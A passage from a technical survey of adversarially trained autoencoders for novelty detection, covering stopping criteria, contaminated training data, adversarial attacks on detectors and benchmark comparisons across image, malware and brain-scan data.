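Sabokrou and colleagues call the choice of when to stop "very critical". They say that stopping too early leaves the networks immature and that training for too long confuses $R$. Salehi and colleagues instead blame the discriminator, which has trouble once the reconstructions look real. This fits GAN theory, in which perfect reconstructions reduce the discriminator to chance, so better reconstructions can make the discriminator a worse novelty detector.

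Sabokrou and colleagues admit that ALOCC's stopping criterion, a limit on the pixel error, is subjective. The criterion also depends only on $R$, although the discriminator provides the novelty score.

In *Old is Gold*, Zaheer, Lee and colleagues (2020) measured how much this matters by training a network much like ALOCC on the UCSD Ped2 videos of pedestrians and computing the AUROC after each epoch, or pass through the training data. The AUROC rose and fell sharply, even between consecutive epochs. They cut each video frame into patches and gave the frame the highest novelty score of any patch, so a change in the discriminator's output on one patch could change the frame's score.

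### Good and bad reconstructions

To stabilise the score, Zaheer and colleagues' method, OGNet, adds a second training phase in which the discriminator learns to separate good reconstructions from bad ones instead of real images from reconstructions. The first phase is ordinary ALOCC training, with a copy of the autoencoder saved after the first epoch. This early copy, $R_{old}$, produces poor reconstructions. In the second phase, both autoencoders stay fixed and only the discriminator trains, for 75 steps.

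The good examples are original training images and their reconstructions by the fully trained $R$. Some of the bad examples are reconstructions by $R_{old}$. The others imitate the reconstruction of a novel input. OGNet takes two training images, rebuilds both with $R_{old}$ and averages the results pixel by pixel:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{R_{old}(x_i) + R_{old}(x_j)}{2}$$

This blend can contain shadows and odd shapes that no familiar image has. OGNet then passes it through the trained autoencoder, and $R(\bar{x})$ is the bad example. With 1 as the label for good reconstructions, the discriminator maximises

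$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\log D(x)] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[\log D(R(x))] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(R_{old}(x)))] + (1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(R(\bar{x})))]$$

Zaheer and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1 and $\beta$ to 0.001, so nearly all the weight among the bad examples goes to the rebuilt blends. The novelty score still comes from $D(R(x))$, as in ALOCC. According to Wang and colleagues, an earlier method, MO-GAAL, similarly stops updating a GAN's generator before it converges and uses the imperfect outputs as artificial outliers.

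The table shows how the choice of examples affected the AUROC on Ped2. The first row is the network before the second phase.

| Good examples | Bad examples | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | Reconstructions | 0.929 |
| Reconstructions | Old reconstructions | 0.944 |
| Originals and reconstructions | Old reconstructions | 0.951 |
| Originals and reconstructions | Rebuilt blends | 0.959 |
| Originals and reconstructions | Old reconstructions and blends that $R$ has not rebuilt | 0.885 |
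| Originals and reconstructions | Old reconstructions and rebuilt blends | 0.981 |

The full method raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.981, but omitting the final pass through $R$ lowered it to 0.885, worse than with no second phase. Without that pass, the discriminator was trained on the blends directly, although at test time it evaluates only outputs of $R$. It had probably learned to recognise flaws that $R$ removes, so this training was useless or misleading at test time. Artificial anomalies can therefore worsen detection if they differ from what the discriminator will receive in use.

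OGNet also outperformed ALOCC on the Caltech-256 photographs by about 0.04 to 0.06 AUROC, scoring 0.982, 0.977 and 0.981 with one, three and five familiar categories.

Zaheer and colleagues trained the first phase for 20 to 30 epochs because the original network's AUROC had its highest peaks in that range. Finding those peaks requires labelled anomalies, which a user with only familiar data wouldn't have. The result of 0.981 therefore doesn't show how well the method works when the user can't locate the peaks.

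They provide some evidence that the choice isn't crucial. When they started the second phase after various epochs of the first, the AUROC soon reached a similar level each time, and further steps didn't reduce it. It also made little difference which of the first ten epochs the early autoencoder came from. Averaging the weights of all earlier autoencoders worked about as well and avoids choosing an epoch. But these checks all used Ped2, so training may be less stable on other data sets. In *Stabilizing Adversarially Learned One-Class Novelty Detection Using Pseudo Anomalies*, Zaheer, Lee and colleagues (2022) later added a general stopping criterion and tested the approach on six data sets, including medical and network-security data.

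The second phase can't repair an autoencoder that has already collapsed. In the two-value example, a collapsed $R$ turns +1, −1 and 0.5 all into +1. The discriminator gives all three the same output, however well it has learned to separate good reconstructions from bad ones, so the AUROC is still 0.5.

### Lower error can mean worse detection

Training for too long can make detection worse even without an unstable discriminator. The networks that You and colleagues trained on product photographs had no discriminator, yet their detection peaked and then fell while the training error continued to shrink. De Melo Costa, Rimmel and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Convergence Collapse in Fixed-Target Anomaly Detectors via Kernel-Anchored Locality Regularization*, found the same pattern in tabular data. In what they call "convergence collapse", the network gets so good at reproducing its input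 that it reproduces anomalies too. This is different from code collapse and mode collapse.

On fetal heart-rate recordings, an autoencoder's AUROC after 3,000 epochs was 0.128 below its early peak. The best epoch varied by a factor of more than 100 across three kinds of detector and three random seeds. A denoising autoencoder's AUROC fell by between 0.004 and 0.070 on six other data sets after just 100 epochs, so the drop is sometimes negligible.

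Error on held-out familiar data may not reveal that a detector is getting worse at spotting anomalies. De Melo Costa and colleagues tested a related detector that learns to predict the negative of its input, and found that its held-out error stayed close to its training error throughout, with a median difference of 0.01. The network's errors on anomalies shrink along with its errors on familiar data, which can only be detected by testing on anomalies. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which the network would do worse on new familiar data.

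They restrict the network instead of looking for the right moment to stop. They start with a detector that reconstructs each input as a weighted average of the training inputs, with closer ones weighted more heavily. This average can't leave the region that the training inputs enclose, so the error grows as an input moves away from that region. They then train a network whose novelty score can differ from this detector's by no more than a fixed amount. With a limit of 0.5, the final AUROC was at least 0.02 below its peak on 5 of 47 data sets, compared with 14 when the limit was too loose to have any effect. They didn't separately test anomalies inside the enclosed region, such as a blend of two familiar images. All the tests used tabular data and networks without discriminators, so the method wasn't tested on adversarially trained image detectors.

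### Monitoring and stopping without novel examples

The usual rule is to stop when the error on held-out familiar data stops improving. In *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders*, training ends after 10 epochs without improvement. In *Assesing the Viability of Unsupervised Learning with Autoencoders for Predictive Maintenance* (2026), a study of helicopter engines, training ends after 25 such epochs and the best weights are restored. Perera and colleagues kept the OCGAN model with the lowest held-out error, and chose the learning rate and code size the same way.

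This rule needs no novel examples and can detect a collapse that raises the error on familiar inputs, but it favours networks that copy their inputs well, such as those with longer codes.

Other rules need information that may not be available in novelty detection. *OpenGAN* (Kong and Ramanan, 2021) uses validation to choose which version of a GAN's discriminator to keep, and trains with some real examples from outside the familiar classes. EntropyStop and GradStop need no labels, but De Melo Costa and colleagues describe them as methods for use when the training data already contains unlabelled outliers.

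With only familiar data, the following procedure covers the failures described above:

1. Split the familiar data into training, monitoring and calibration sets. Use the calibration set only for the threshold, not to choose the network.
2. Save the networks after every epoch, and record the mean and the 99th percentile of the error on the monitoring set. If the network loses a kind of image that makes up 3% of the data, the mean may barely change, but the 99th percentile should rise sharply.
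3. Compare the codes of the monitoring images with the prior. For a uniform prior, each number should have a variance of about 1/3, and only about 1% of its values should lie within 0.01 of an edge.
4. Decode the same random codes each time and look at the images. Measure the average distance between pairs of them and compare it with the average for training images. Then encode the decoded images again. For a uniform prior, an average error near 0.5 per number means that the codes are almost completely lost.
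5. If the discriminator provides the novelty score, check whether it ranks the monitoring images in a similar order after successive epochs. Large changes in the order indicate an unstable score. Averaging the scores from several saved versions may help.
6. Discard the versions that fail these checks. Among the rest, choose the earliest one with an error close to the lowest, since further training may only improve copying. Repeat with several random seeds, and fix the rule before looking at any labelled test results.

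The limits in these checks are matters of judgement. For example, OCGAN's codes may never fill the cube evenly, and a harmless change in the discriminator can reorder familiar images with nearly equal scores.

The hand-altered images suggested earlier for choosing loss weights can provide a further check. But artificial anomalies can be poor substitutes for real ones, as Zaheer and colleagues' failed variant shows.

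These checks use only familiar data, so they can't show how well the network rebuilds novel inputs. The earlier diagonal example with a Gaussian prior would pass all of them, with the variance checked against the prior's value of 1 instead of 1/3, even though it rebuilds (100, 100) perfectly. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for inputs with low error, which could find this fault because the search extends beyond the familiar data.

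## Contaminated training data and deliberate attacks

The checks in the previous section assume that the training and monitoring images are familiar and that nobody has altered the inputs. But a large training set may contain unnoticed anomalies because checking it by hand is expensive, and someone who wants to mislead a detector can alter an input to change its score.

### Anomalies in the training set

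An autoencoder learns to rebuild whatever it is trained on, including anomalies. In *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders*, Beggel, Pfeiffer and Bischl (2019) trained one on MNIST images, 95% of them 0s (the familiar class) and 5% of them 2s (the anomalies). At first, the error on 0s fell quickly while the error on 2s stayed high. After a few hundred epochs, the error on 2s was falling faster. When training converged, after more than 4,000 epochs, the network rebuilt both digits about equally well.

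The likely reason is that images with larger remaining errors have more effect on the weights. Suppose there are 95 familiar images and five anomalies, and the network is wrong by 1 in some pixel of each. Under squared error, each image's gradient is proportional to its pixel error, so the familiar images contribute 95 units and the anomalies 5. Later the pixel error might be 0.02 on the familiar images and 0.8 on the anomalies. The contributions are then 1.9 and 4, so most of the training goes into rebuilding the anomalies. Beggel and colleagues point out that stopping early or using a smaller network also leaves the familiar images badly rebuilt.

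### Rejecting suspects by their codes

Their solution uses an adversarial autoencoder, whose latent discriminator matches the codes to a Gaussian prior. The code has only two numbers. Even when the training set contained anomalies, their codes tended to lie where the prior has a low density. The method looks for these codes during training, in three phases:

1. Train the adversarial autoencoder on all the images for 500 epochs.
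2. Fit a one-class SVM, which draws a boundary around most of a set of points, to the codes, with a setting that leaves about 2% of them outside. Drop those images and train on the rest for 100 epochs. Do this ten times.
3. Find the fifth of the dropped images with the highest reconstruction errors, and train the network to rebuild them worse.

All three phases use the same weighted loss, $\sum_i w_i L(x_i, \hat{x}_i)$, where $L$ is the reconstruction error. The weight $w_i$ is 1 for a trusted image, 0 for a dropped image and negative for the images singled out in phase 3.

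Phase 3 has to be selective because many of the dropped images are familiar. If each round drops 2% of the remaining images, ten rounds drop about 18% of the training set, but only 5% of the set is anomalous. A familiar image outside the boundary still resembles the images inside it, so the network continues to rebuild it with low error, and it does not get a negative weight.

At test time, the detector flags an input if its error is above the 90th percentile of the training errors or if the likelihood of its code is below the 10th percentile. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of novel images caught and the share of familiar images accepted. The novel test images belong to the same class as the hidden anomalies.

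| Familiar class, hidden anomalies | Share hidden | Plain autoencoder | Adversarial autoencoder | With rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0, digit 2 | 1% | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Digit 0, digit 2 | 0.1% | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| T-shirts, boots | 1% | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| T-shirts, boots | 0.1% | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| T-shirts, pullovers | 1% | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| T-shirts, pullovers | 0.1% | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

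Rejection helped in every row, and most with pullovers, which look a lot like T-shirts. With 5% hidden anomalies, Beggel and colleagues report gains of more than 20% over the adversarial autoencoder. The gain on classes absent from the training set was only 0.01 to 0.03 at the two lower rates.

The plain autoencoder's low scores are weaker evidence. Contamination can't be their main cause, because they hardly change when the share of hidden anomalies falls from 1% to 0.1%, and they are about the same for novel classes that were never in the training set. The main cause is probably the threshold, which is set from the errors on the training images. Those errors fall over thousands of epochs while the errors on new images from familiar classes remain higher, so the detector raises many false alarms. The plain autoencoder also had a code of 32 numbers instead of two, so the table doesn't show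 how much the latent discriminator contributes.

### When rejection fails

The latent discriminator evaluates the distribution of all the codes together, so its objective doesn't push anomalies to the edge. If the encoder put all the 2s in a small group near the centre and arranged the 0s around them, the codes could still follow the Gaussian exactly, and the 2s would have the most likely codes. Beggel and colleagues acknowledge that a small cluster of anomalies can get a higher likelihood than familiar images near the boundary. They expect such anomalies to have high reconstruction errors, but an autoencoder trained on a whole cluster of them may reconstruct them well.

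Rejection also fails when there are too many anomalies. Suppose they make up 30% of the training set. Even if every dropped image were an anomaly, ten rounds would remove only 18% of the set, and about 14% of the remaining images would still be anomalies. Dropping more in each round would help, but choosing the right amount requires a rough idea of the contamination rate.

Newer methods have similar limits. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to clean the data before training the detector, without requiring the contamination rate. The method trains a separate autoencoder for ten epochs, measures how much the similarity between each input and its reconstruction fluctuates from one epoch to the next, and removes the inputs with unusual fluctuations. Across eight detectors and ten data sets, the F1 score rose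 by 11.2% on average, and the cleaning kept at least 90% of the normal data. But the method relies on anomalies being rare, so it works poorly when they are numerous, and it removes some inputs even from a clean training set.

*Leveraging Learning Bias for Noisy Anomaly Detection* (2025) also relies on rarity. It trains several models on different random subsets and treats an input as suspect if their scores for it differ widely. *RoCA* (2025) argues that discarding suspects wastes the little information available about anomalies, and instead uses them as examples of what to avoid.

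### How much contamination costs

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured how much contaminated training data harms detection on SWaT, a set of sensor records from a water-treatment testbed. They added records of attacks on the plant to the normal training data, in amounts from 1% to 10% of its size. The table gives the F1 score with clean training data and the largest drop from that score for five of their 11 detectors.

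| Detector | F1 with clean data | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder for sequences of records | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor, which compares a point's density with its neighbours' | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Autoencoder for single records | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| PCA | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 0.000 |

The sequence autoencoder fell to about 0.440 with only 1% contamination, while the ordinary autoencoder declined gradually to 0.566 at 10%. PCA was much more stable, probably because a few anomalies rarely change the directions in which the data varies most. So the detector that performs best on clean data is not always the best choice when the training data may be contaminated.

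This was a severe test because the added records came from the same attacks that the detectors later had to find. The sequence autoencoder may have trained on some of its own test records, because Ozbek and colleagues drew the added records from a random split of the whole attack period and tested on the second half of that period. But they set every threshold using clean, labelled data, which a real user may not have. None of the detectors had a discriminator.

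*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), an earlier study of SWaT, reported more reassuring results. The autoencoder it tested continues to train while in use, and withstood deliberate poisoning of its training data for all ten attacks considered. An attacker who must influence a running detector may face a harder task than one whose attack records are already in the archived training data.

### Why reconstruction error can be manipulated

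An attacker can also leave the training data alone and alter the inputs, either to hide a novel one or to trigger a false alarm. Both are possible because the novelty score $s(x)$ changes smoothly with every pixel, and the effects of many small changes add up. If no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$, the score can change by roughly

$$\epsilon \sum_i \left| \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

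Random noise is much less effective than a deliberate attack, because the pixel changes that raise the novelty score largely cancel those that lower it. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST image affect the score equally strongly, an attack that coordinates the changes shifts it about $\sqrt{784} = 28$ times as far as typical random noise of the same size.

*Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) found this difference in detectors that identify AI-generated images by how well an autoencoder rebuilds them. Alterations designed to fool other detectors reduced these detectors' accuracy to about 50%, no better than guessing, while random noise reduced it much less. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reaches the same conclusion.

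An unstable encoder makes the problem worse. An ordinary encoder may give two nearly identical inputs very different codes, and their reconstruction errors (the distance from each input to its reconstruction) can then differ by much more than the distance between the inputs. This could not happen if the reconstruction were always the closest image the decoder can produce. *Robustness of Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact* (Goodge, Hooi and colleagues, 2020) addresses this instability by adjusting the code at test time to improve the reconstruction. The paper studies attackers who disguise anomalies in industrial data as normal.

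### Discriminators don't provide protection

Training with a discriminator does not by itself protect a detector against attack. The best evidence comes from *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, in which Lo, Oza and Patel (2021) built seven detectors with the same encoder and decoder layers. They altered every test image, raising the error of familiar images and lowering that of novel ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, no pixel changed by more than about 0.1 on MNIST or 0.03 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the mean AUROC for five of the detectors.

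| Detector | Discriminators | MNIST | MNIST, attacked | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | None | 0.964 | 0.051 | 0.550 | 0.034 |
| Adversarial autoencoder | Latent | 0.973 | 0.056 | 0.555 | 0.051 |
| ALOCC | Image | 0.961 | 0.141 | 0.551 | 0.037 |
| GPND | Both | 0.946 | 0.128 | 0.559 | 0.027 |
| ARAE | None | 0.965 | 0.133 | 0.578 | 0.087 |

All five detectors were far worse than chance under attack, whether or not they had discriminators.

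OCGAN was not in this test, but in theory it should resist attacks that alter a novel input slightly to make it pass as normal. If every code decodes to an in-class image, the reconstruction error of a novel input can't fall below its distance from the nearest in-class image, and a small alteration can't reduce that distance by much. This doesn't prevent false alarms, because a slightly altered 8 may get the code of a quite different 8 and so have a high error.

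False alarms were also the greater weakness in practice. When Lo and colleagues altered only the familiar images, the plain autoencoder's AUROC on MNIST fell from 0.964 to 0.167, whereas altering only the novel images lowered it to 0.939. The difference was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the AUROC fell from 0.550 to 0.111 with altered familiar images and to 0.332 with altered novel ones. A calibrated threshold doesn't help, because altered images don't come from the same distribution as the calibration set.

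Keeping the network secret gives only partial protection. Lo and colleagues designed image alterations to fool a separately trained GPND, then tested them on the plain autoencoder, whose AUROC was 0.790 on MNIST but only 0.227 on CIFAR-10.

### ARAE and the limits of its training

Salehi and colleagues trained ARAE on altered images mainly to improve detection on ordinary inputs. In Lo and colleagues' tests, ARAE did slightly better than a plain autoencoder on unaltered images, with an AUROC of 0.578 compared with 0.550 on CIFAR-10. Under attack on MNIST, ARAE scored 0.133 and the plain autoencoder 0.051. Both scores are too low to be useful, since random guessing would score about 0.5.

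One reason is that ARAE trains on a fairly weak attack, which changes the input to move its code as far as possible. This attack only lowered the plain autoencoder's AUROC on MNIST to 0.773, because a large shift in the code need not produce a large reconstruction error. Training a plain autoencoder on changes that raise the reconstruction error itself gave an AUROC of 0.357 under the full attack.

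Salehi and colleagues' own test of robustness was also too easy, because they altered only familiar images. Lo and colleagues found that an autoencoder scored 0.745 when they altered only the familiar images, but 0.357 when they altered all the test images. Goodge and colleagues altered only anomalies. Under the full attack, their defence scored 0.104 on MNIST.

Bouman and Heskes have a different objection to ARAE. They doubt that it makes an autoencoder reliable, because anomalies can have codes close to those of normal data. They infer this from experiments on other autoencoders and did not test ARAE, but the objection is reasonable. ARAE trains only on images within a small distance of the training images, which does not constrain how the network treats inputs further away. An autoencoder can rebuild some of these distant inputs with zero error, and an attacker who can submit any input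 could look for one instead of altering an existing image.

### Stronger defences

Lo and colleagues' defence restricts the code so that alterations to an image affect it less. It replaces each vector in the encoder's output grid with a multiple of one learned direction, then describes the grid of multiples using eight learned patterns. The decoder therefore receives only eight numbers per image. The network also trains on altered familiar images.

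The defence raised the plain autoencoder's AUROC under attack to 0.706 on MNIST, and its AUROC on unaltered images rose slightly, to 0.973. Lo and colleagues also designed two attacks to target the defence, and neither did more damage than the original one. However, the AUROC under attack was only 0.412 with both 0s and 2s as familiar classes, and 0.246 on CIFAR-10 with one familiar class. On MNIST, adding the defence to detectors with discriminators gave 0.608 for the adversarial autoencoder and 0.741 for GPND, so the discriminators had no consistent effect here either.

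Training an autoencoder on altered familiar images can make it worse at detecting altered novel ones. In a test on MNIST where only the novel images were altered, this training reduced the plain autoencoder's AUROC from 0.939 to 0.753. Lo and colleagues suggest that the network overfits to altered familiar images, the only altered images available for training.

Later tests confirm that the problem extends beyond autoencoders. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) tested ten detectors with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Under these attacks, Lo and colleagues' defence had an AUROC of 0.773 on MNIST and 0.296 on CIFAR-10, and Goodge and colleagues' had 0.286 and 0.020. PatchCore, which compares features from a pretrained image network with stored features of normal images, had 0.024 and 0.025.

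*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) likewise found that attacks reduced the AUROC of a detector built on a large pretrained model from above 0.75 to between 0.21 and 0.34. With four normal examples per category, its defence raised the AUROC to 0.762 on MVTec-AD and to about 0.6 on two other industrial data sets. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) reports an AUROC of 1.0 however strongly the attacker alters the anomalies, but only on artificial data.

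*RODEO* (2025) does much better on CIFAR-10 with one familiar class, achieving an AUROC of 0.874 on unaltered images and 0.702 under a strong attack. It also trains on artificial novel images, so it can learn to resist both false alarms and disguised anomalies.

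## How well these detectors perform

On unaltered images, adversarially trained autoencoders were among the best novelty detectors of 2019, though their lead was small. Scores have risen a lot since then, mostly through methods without a discriminator.

### The picture in 2019

Perera and colleagues compared OCGAN with nine other detectors on MNIST and CIFAR-10, treating one class at a time as familiar. One, Deep SVDD, trains a network to map familiar images close to a single point, and scores an input by its distance from that point. Another, kernel density estimation, is decades older and scores an image by how close its raw pixels are to those of the training images. The table gives the mean AUROC for OCGAN and seven of the others.

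| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| OCGAN | 0.975 | 0.657 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.970 | 0.583 |
| Autoregressive novelty detector | 0.967 | 0.617 |
| One-class SVM | 0.951 | 0.586 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.948 | 0.648 |
| AnoGAN | 0.913 | 0.618 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 0.877 | 0.536 |
| Kernel density estimation | 0.814 | 0.610 |

On MNIST, OCGAN's AUROC was only 0.005 higher than that of the variational autoencoder, which has no discriminator. Perera and colleagues write that OCGAN had the best AUROC for nine of the ten digits, but in their table it leads for six and ties for two. Its largest leads over the variational autoencoder were on 5s and 8s, at 0.016 each, which fits the idea that a network trained on complicated digits can also produce other digits. The digit 1 does little to distinguish the detectors, since all ten scored at least 0.992 on it.

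The CIFAR-10 average hides large differences between classes:

| Familiar class | OCGAN | Deep SVDD | AnoGAN | Variational autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 0.757 | 0.617 | 0.671 | 0.700 |
| Car | 0.531 | 0.659 | 0.547 | 0.386 |
| Bird | 0.640 | 0.508 | 0.529 | 0.679 |
| Cat | 0.620 | 0.591 | 0.545 | 0.535 |
| Deer | 0.723 | 0.609 | 0.651 | 0.748 |
| Dog | 0.620 | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.523 |
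| Frog | 0.723 | 0.677 | 0.585 | 0.687 |
| Horse | 0.575 | 0.673 | 0.625 | 0.493 |
| Ship | 0.820 | 0.759 | 0.758 | 0.696 |
| Truck | 0.554 | 0.731 | 0.665 | 0.386 |

With cars, trucks or horses as the familiar class, OCGAN did little better than guessing. The variational autoencoder did worse than guessing on cars and trucks, so it usually rebuilt other things better than the vehicles it had trained on. A likely reason is that pixel error depends partly on how detailed an image is. Aeroplanes and ships often appear against plain sky or water, which is easy to rebuild, so their errors are lower than those of most novel images. Cars and trucks have more edges and fine detail, so their errors are higher. If so, OCGAN's good score for ships is weak evidence that it recognises them.

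On CIFAR-10, OCGAN was the best of the ten detectors only for cats and ships. Its average lead over Deep SVDD was 0.008, but the difference ranged from 0.140 in OCGAN's favour for aeroplanes to 0.177 in Deep SVDD's favour for trucks. If we treat the ten classes as a sample, the standard error of the average difference is about 0.036, so the two detectors are effectively tied. Perera and colleagues call the CIFAR-10 results comparable and conclude that OCGAN works best when each image shows a single concept, as in MNIST.

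### Why such tables mislead

Researchers used two protocols. The first trains on 80% of the familiar images and tests on the other 20% plus an equal number of novel ones. The second keeps the data set's own division into training and test images, and tests on all the test images from every class. For one MNIST digit, the first gives about 5,600 training images and 2,800 test images, and the second gives about 6,000 and 10,000. The choice hardly affected OCGAN, which scored 0.977 under the first protocol and 0.975 under the second. It is hard to tell which protocol produced the scores of rival methods, because the text of the OCGAN paper assigns GPND to the second protocol and Deep SVDD to the first, while its tables do the reverse.

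A bigger problem is that the same detector can score very differently in different papers. The OCGAN paper reports an AUROC of 0.932 for GPND on MNIST. GPND's own paper reports 0.980, which is higher than OCGAN's score, and Lo and colleagues got 0.946 when they rebuilt GPND for their tests of attacks. The 0.048 gap between the highest and lowest figures is about nine times OCGAN's lead over the variational autoencoder.

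Reported scores for simple methods vary as much. For the digit 5, Perera and colleagues list the one-class SVM at 0.968, and Yamaç and colleagues at 0.771. Researchers often copy such scores from earlier papers without running the method again. The OCGAN scores in the 2026 table by Yamaç and colleagues match those of 2019 for every digit, so they almost certainly come from the earlier paper. Only the new detector then gets its authors' full attention, current software and a new data split.

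OCGAN's baseline, an autoencoder trained without any discriminator, scored 0.957 on MNIST, while the denoising autoencoder in the comparison table scored only 0.877. Most of OCGAN's apparent lead over the denoising autoencoder therefore comes from using a better autoencoder. On CIFAR-10, Perera and colleagues copied Deep SVDD's preprocessing and also subtracted the average image of the familiar class from every training and test image. They don't report how much this extra step helped.

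Some researchers also tune their detectors on novel images, as the GPND researchers did. Perera and colleagues instead chose their OCGAN model using held-out familiar images, which puts it at a disadvantage against detectors tuned on novel ones. Yamaç and colleagues train for 2,000 steps, test the network every 20 steps on validation images that include anomalies, and keep the best of the 100 versions. Their plain autoencoder scored 0.690 on CIFAR-10 this way, compared with OCGAN's 0.657. The network and preprocessing may explain part of the difference, but picking the best version surely helps, since AUROC can swing widely during training.

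Many of the older results come from a single run or are reported without the spread between runs. Yamaç and colleagues trained their push-and-pull detector ten times on each CIFAR-10 class, and the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.005 to 0.022. If two detectors are each run once, a difference of 0.02 on one class could therefore easily be luck.

### Looking for malware in pictures of programs

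A more recent comparison, in *SAGEGAN* (Wijayasiri, Fok and Thing, 2026), includes several of the older GAN-based detectors. The task is to detect malware among Windows programs, each converted into a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels. The red channel holds the program's bytes, laid out so that neighbouring bytes stay close together. The green channel shows how unusual each step from one byte to the next is compared with harmless programs, and the blue channel shows how random the whole file is compared with them.

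SAGEGAN is an adversarially trained autoencoder with an unusual code. Its encoder produces seven lists of 512 numbers, one for each stage of the generator, instead of a single list at the start. An image discriminator evaluates images made from random codes, as in OCGAN. There is no latent discriminator. SAGEGAN instead matches the average and variance of the encoder's codes to those of a Gaussian prior:

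$$\mathcal{L}_{prior} = \lVert \mu_E - \mu \rVert^2 + \lVert \sigma_E^2 - \sigma^2 \rVert^2$$

Here $\mu_E$ and $\sigma_E^2$ are the mean and variance of the codes of harmless programs, and $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are those of the prior. Comparing only these statistics is more stable than an adversarial game but also weaker. If half of the codes were −1 and half were +1, they would have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, like a standard Gaussian, despite having a very different distribution. A latent discriminator would easily detect the difference. To compensate, SAGEGAN also trains the encoder to recover random codes from the images that the generator makes from them.

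The novelty score is the reconstruction error minus the discriminator's output on the input. Wijayasiri and colleagues trained all the detectors on 10,000 harmless programs and tested them on 5,000 other harmless programs and 10,820 malicious ones from 214 families.

| Detector | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SAGEGAN | 0.898 | 0.882 |
| ECBiGAN, an earlier detector from the same group | 0.864 | 0.831 |
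| GANomaly | 0.847 | 0.809 |
| f-AnoGAN | 0.794 | 0.760 |
| Ordinary GAN | 0.625 | 0.639 |

The order makes sense because GANomaly trains its encoder and decoder together, while f-AnoGAN has to find codes for a fixed generator. But every detector in the comparison is a GAN of some kind. Without a plain autoencoder, one-class SVM or isolation forest, the test can't show whether adversarial training helps. Wijayasiri and colleagues also used labelled malware to choose which version of each network to keep. They describe a separate validation set of malware, but the test set has as many malicious files as the whole collection, so the two sets may overlap.

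The original SAGEGAN study checked its main result with three random seeds. In November 2026, Wijayasiri and other members of the same group published a larger study that used ten seeds and also changed the data split from run to run. The original SAGEGAN's mean AUROC in that study was 0.842, with a standard deviation of 0.018, which puts the earlier figure of 0.898 about three standard deviations above the new mean. GANomaly's 0.847 now looks roughly equal to SAGEGAN's average, although GANomaly's score might also fall over ten runs.

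The study mentioned earlier tests whether adjusting the codes of frozen networks improves detection. Each program's code can move in three small steps. Each step has 47 options: staying put, moving towards or away from the average harmless code in one of the seven lists, or moving either way along one of the 16 main directions in which harmless codes vary. A greedy search tries all the options and picks the one that best reduces the reconstruction error without moving the code far or letting it stray from the harmless codes. A second method learns a policy for choosing the steps. The study also compares the usual Gaussian prior with 48-number samples from a photonic quantum processor.

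| Prior | No refinement | Greedy search | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 512 numbers | 0.842 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| Gaussian, 48 numbers | 0.859 | 0.889 | 0.891 |
| Quantum samples, 48 numbers | 0.857 | 0.892 | 0.894 |

Refinement added about 0.03 in each case. The learned policy hardly improved on the greedy search. The quantum samples gave no measurable advantage in final accuracy over a Gaussian of the same size (95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.014 to 0.020).

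However, it isn't clear that moving the codes caused the improvement. The refined score also includes four extra terms, among them the distance of the code from the average harmless code and the number of steps taken. Wijayasiri and colleagues used labelled malware to choose the weights of these terms from 225 combinations. A detector could add the distance from the average harmless code without moving any codes, and this term closely resembles the code likelihood that GPND uses. The study doesn't include a version with this term and no refinement, which would separate the two effects.

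### Brain scans

Medical imaging researchers have tried all the main families of generative model on the same kind of problem. *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (Mahé, Bannier and colleagues, 2025) reviews 33 studies published between January 2018 and December 2025. Nine used autoencoders, nine variational autoencoders, four GANs and eleven diffusion models, which add noise to a scan and then remove it step by step. Each model learns from healthy brains and then produces a healthy-looking version of a patient's scan. The difference between this version and the original should mark the lesion.

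Many of the studies report the Dice score, which is twice the area where the predicted and true lesions overlap, divided by the sum of their areas. A perfect match gives 1. Computing the score requires a threshold on the difference image, and ten of the 33 studies chose the threshold that gave the best result on the test scans themselves. For brain tumours, the table separates these results from the others.

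| Family | Threshold not chosen on test scans | Threshold chosen on test scans |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoders | 0.39–0.47 | 0.50–0.77 |
| Variational autoencoders | 0.30–0.65 | 0.54–0.62 |
| GANs | 0.63–0.77 | – |
| Diffusion models | 0.38–0.70 | 0.37–0.85 |

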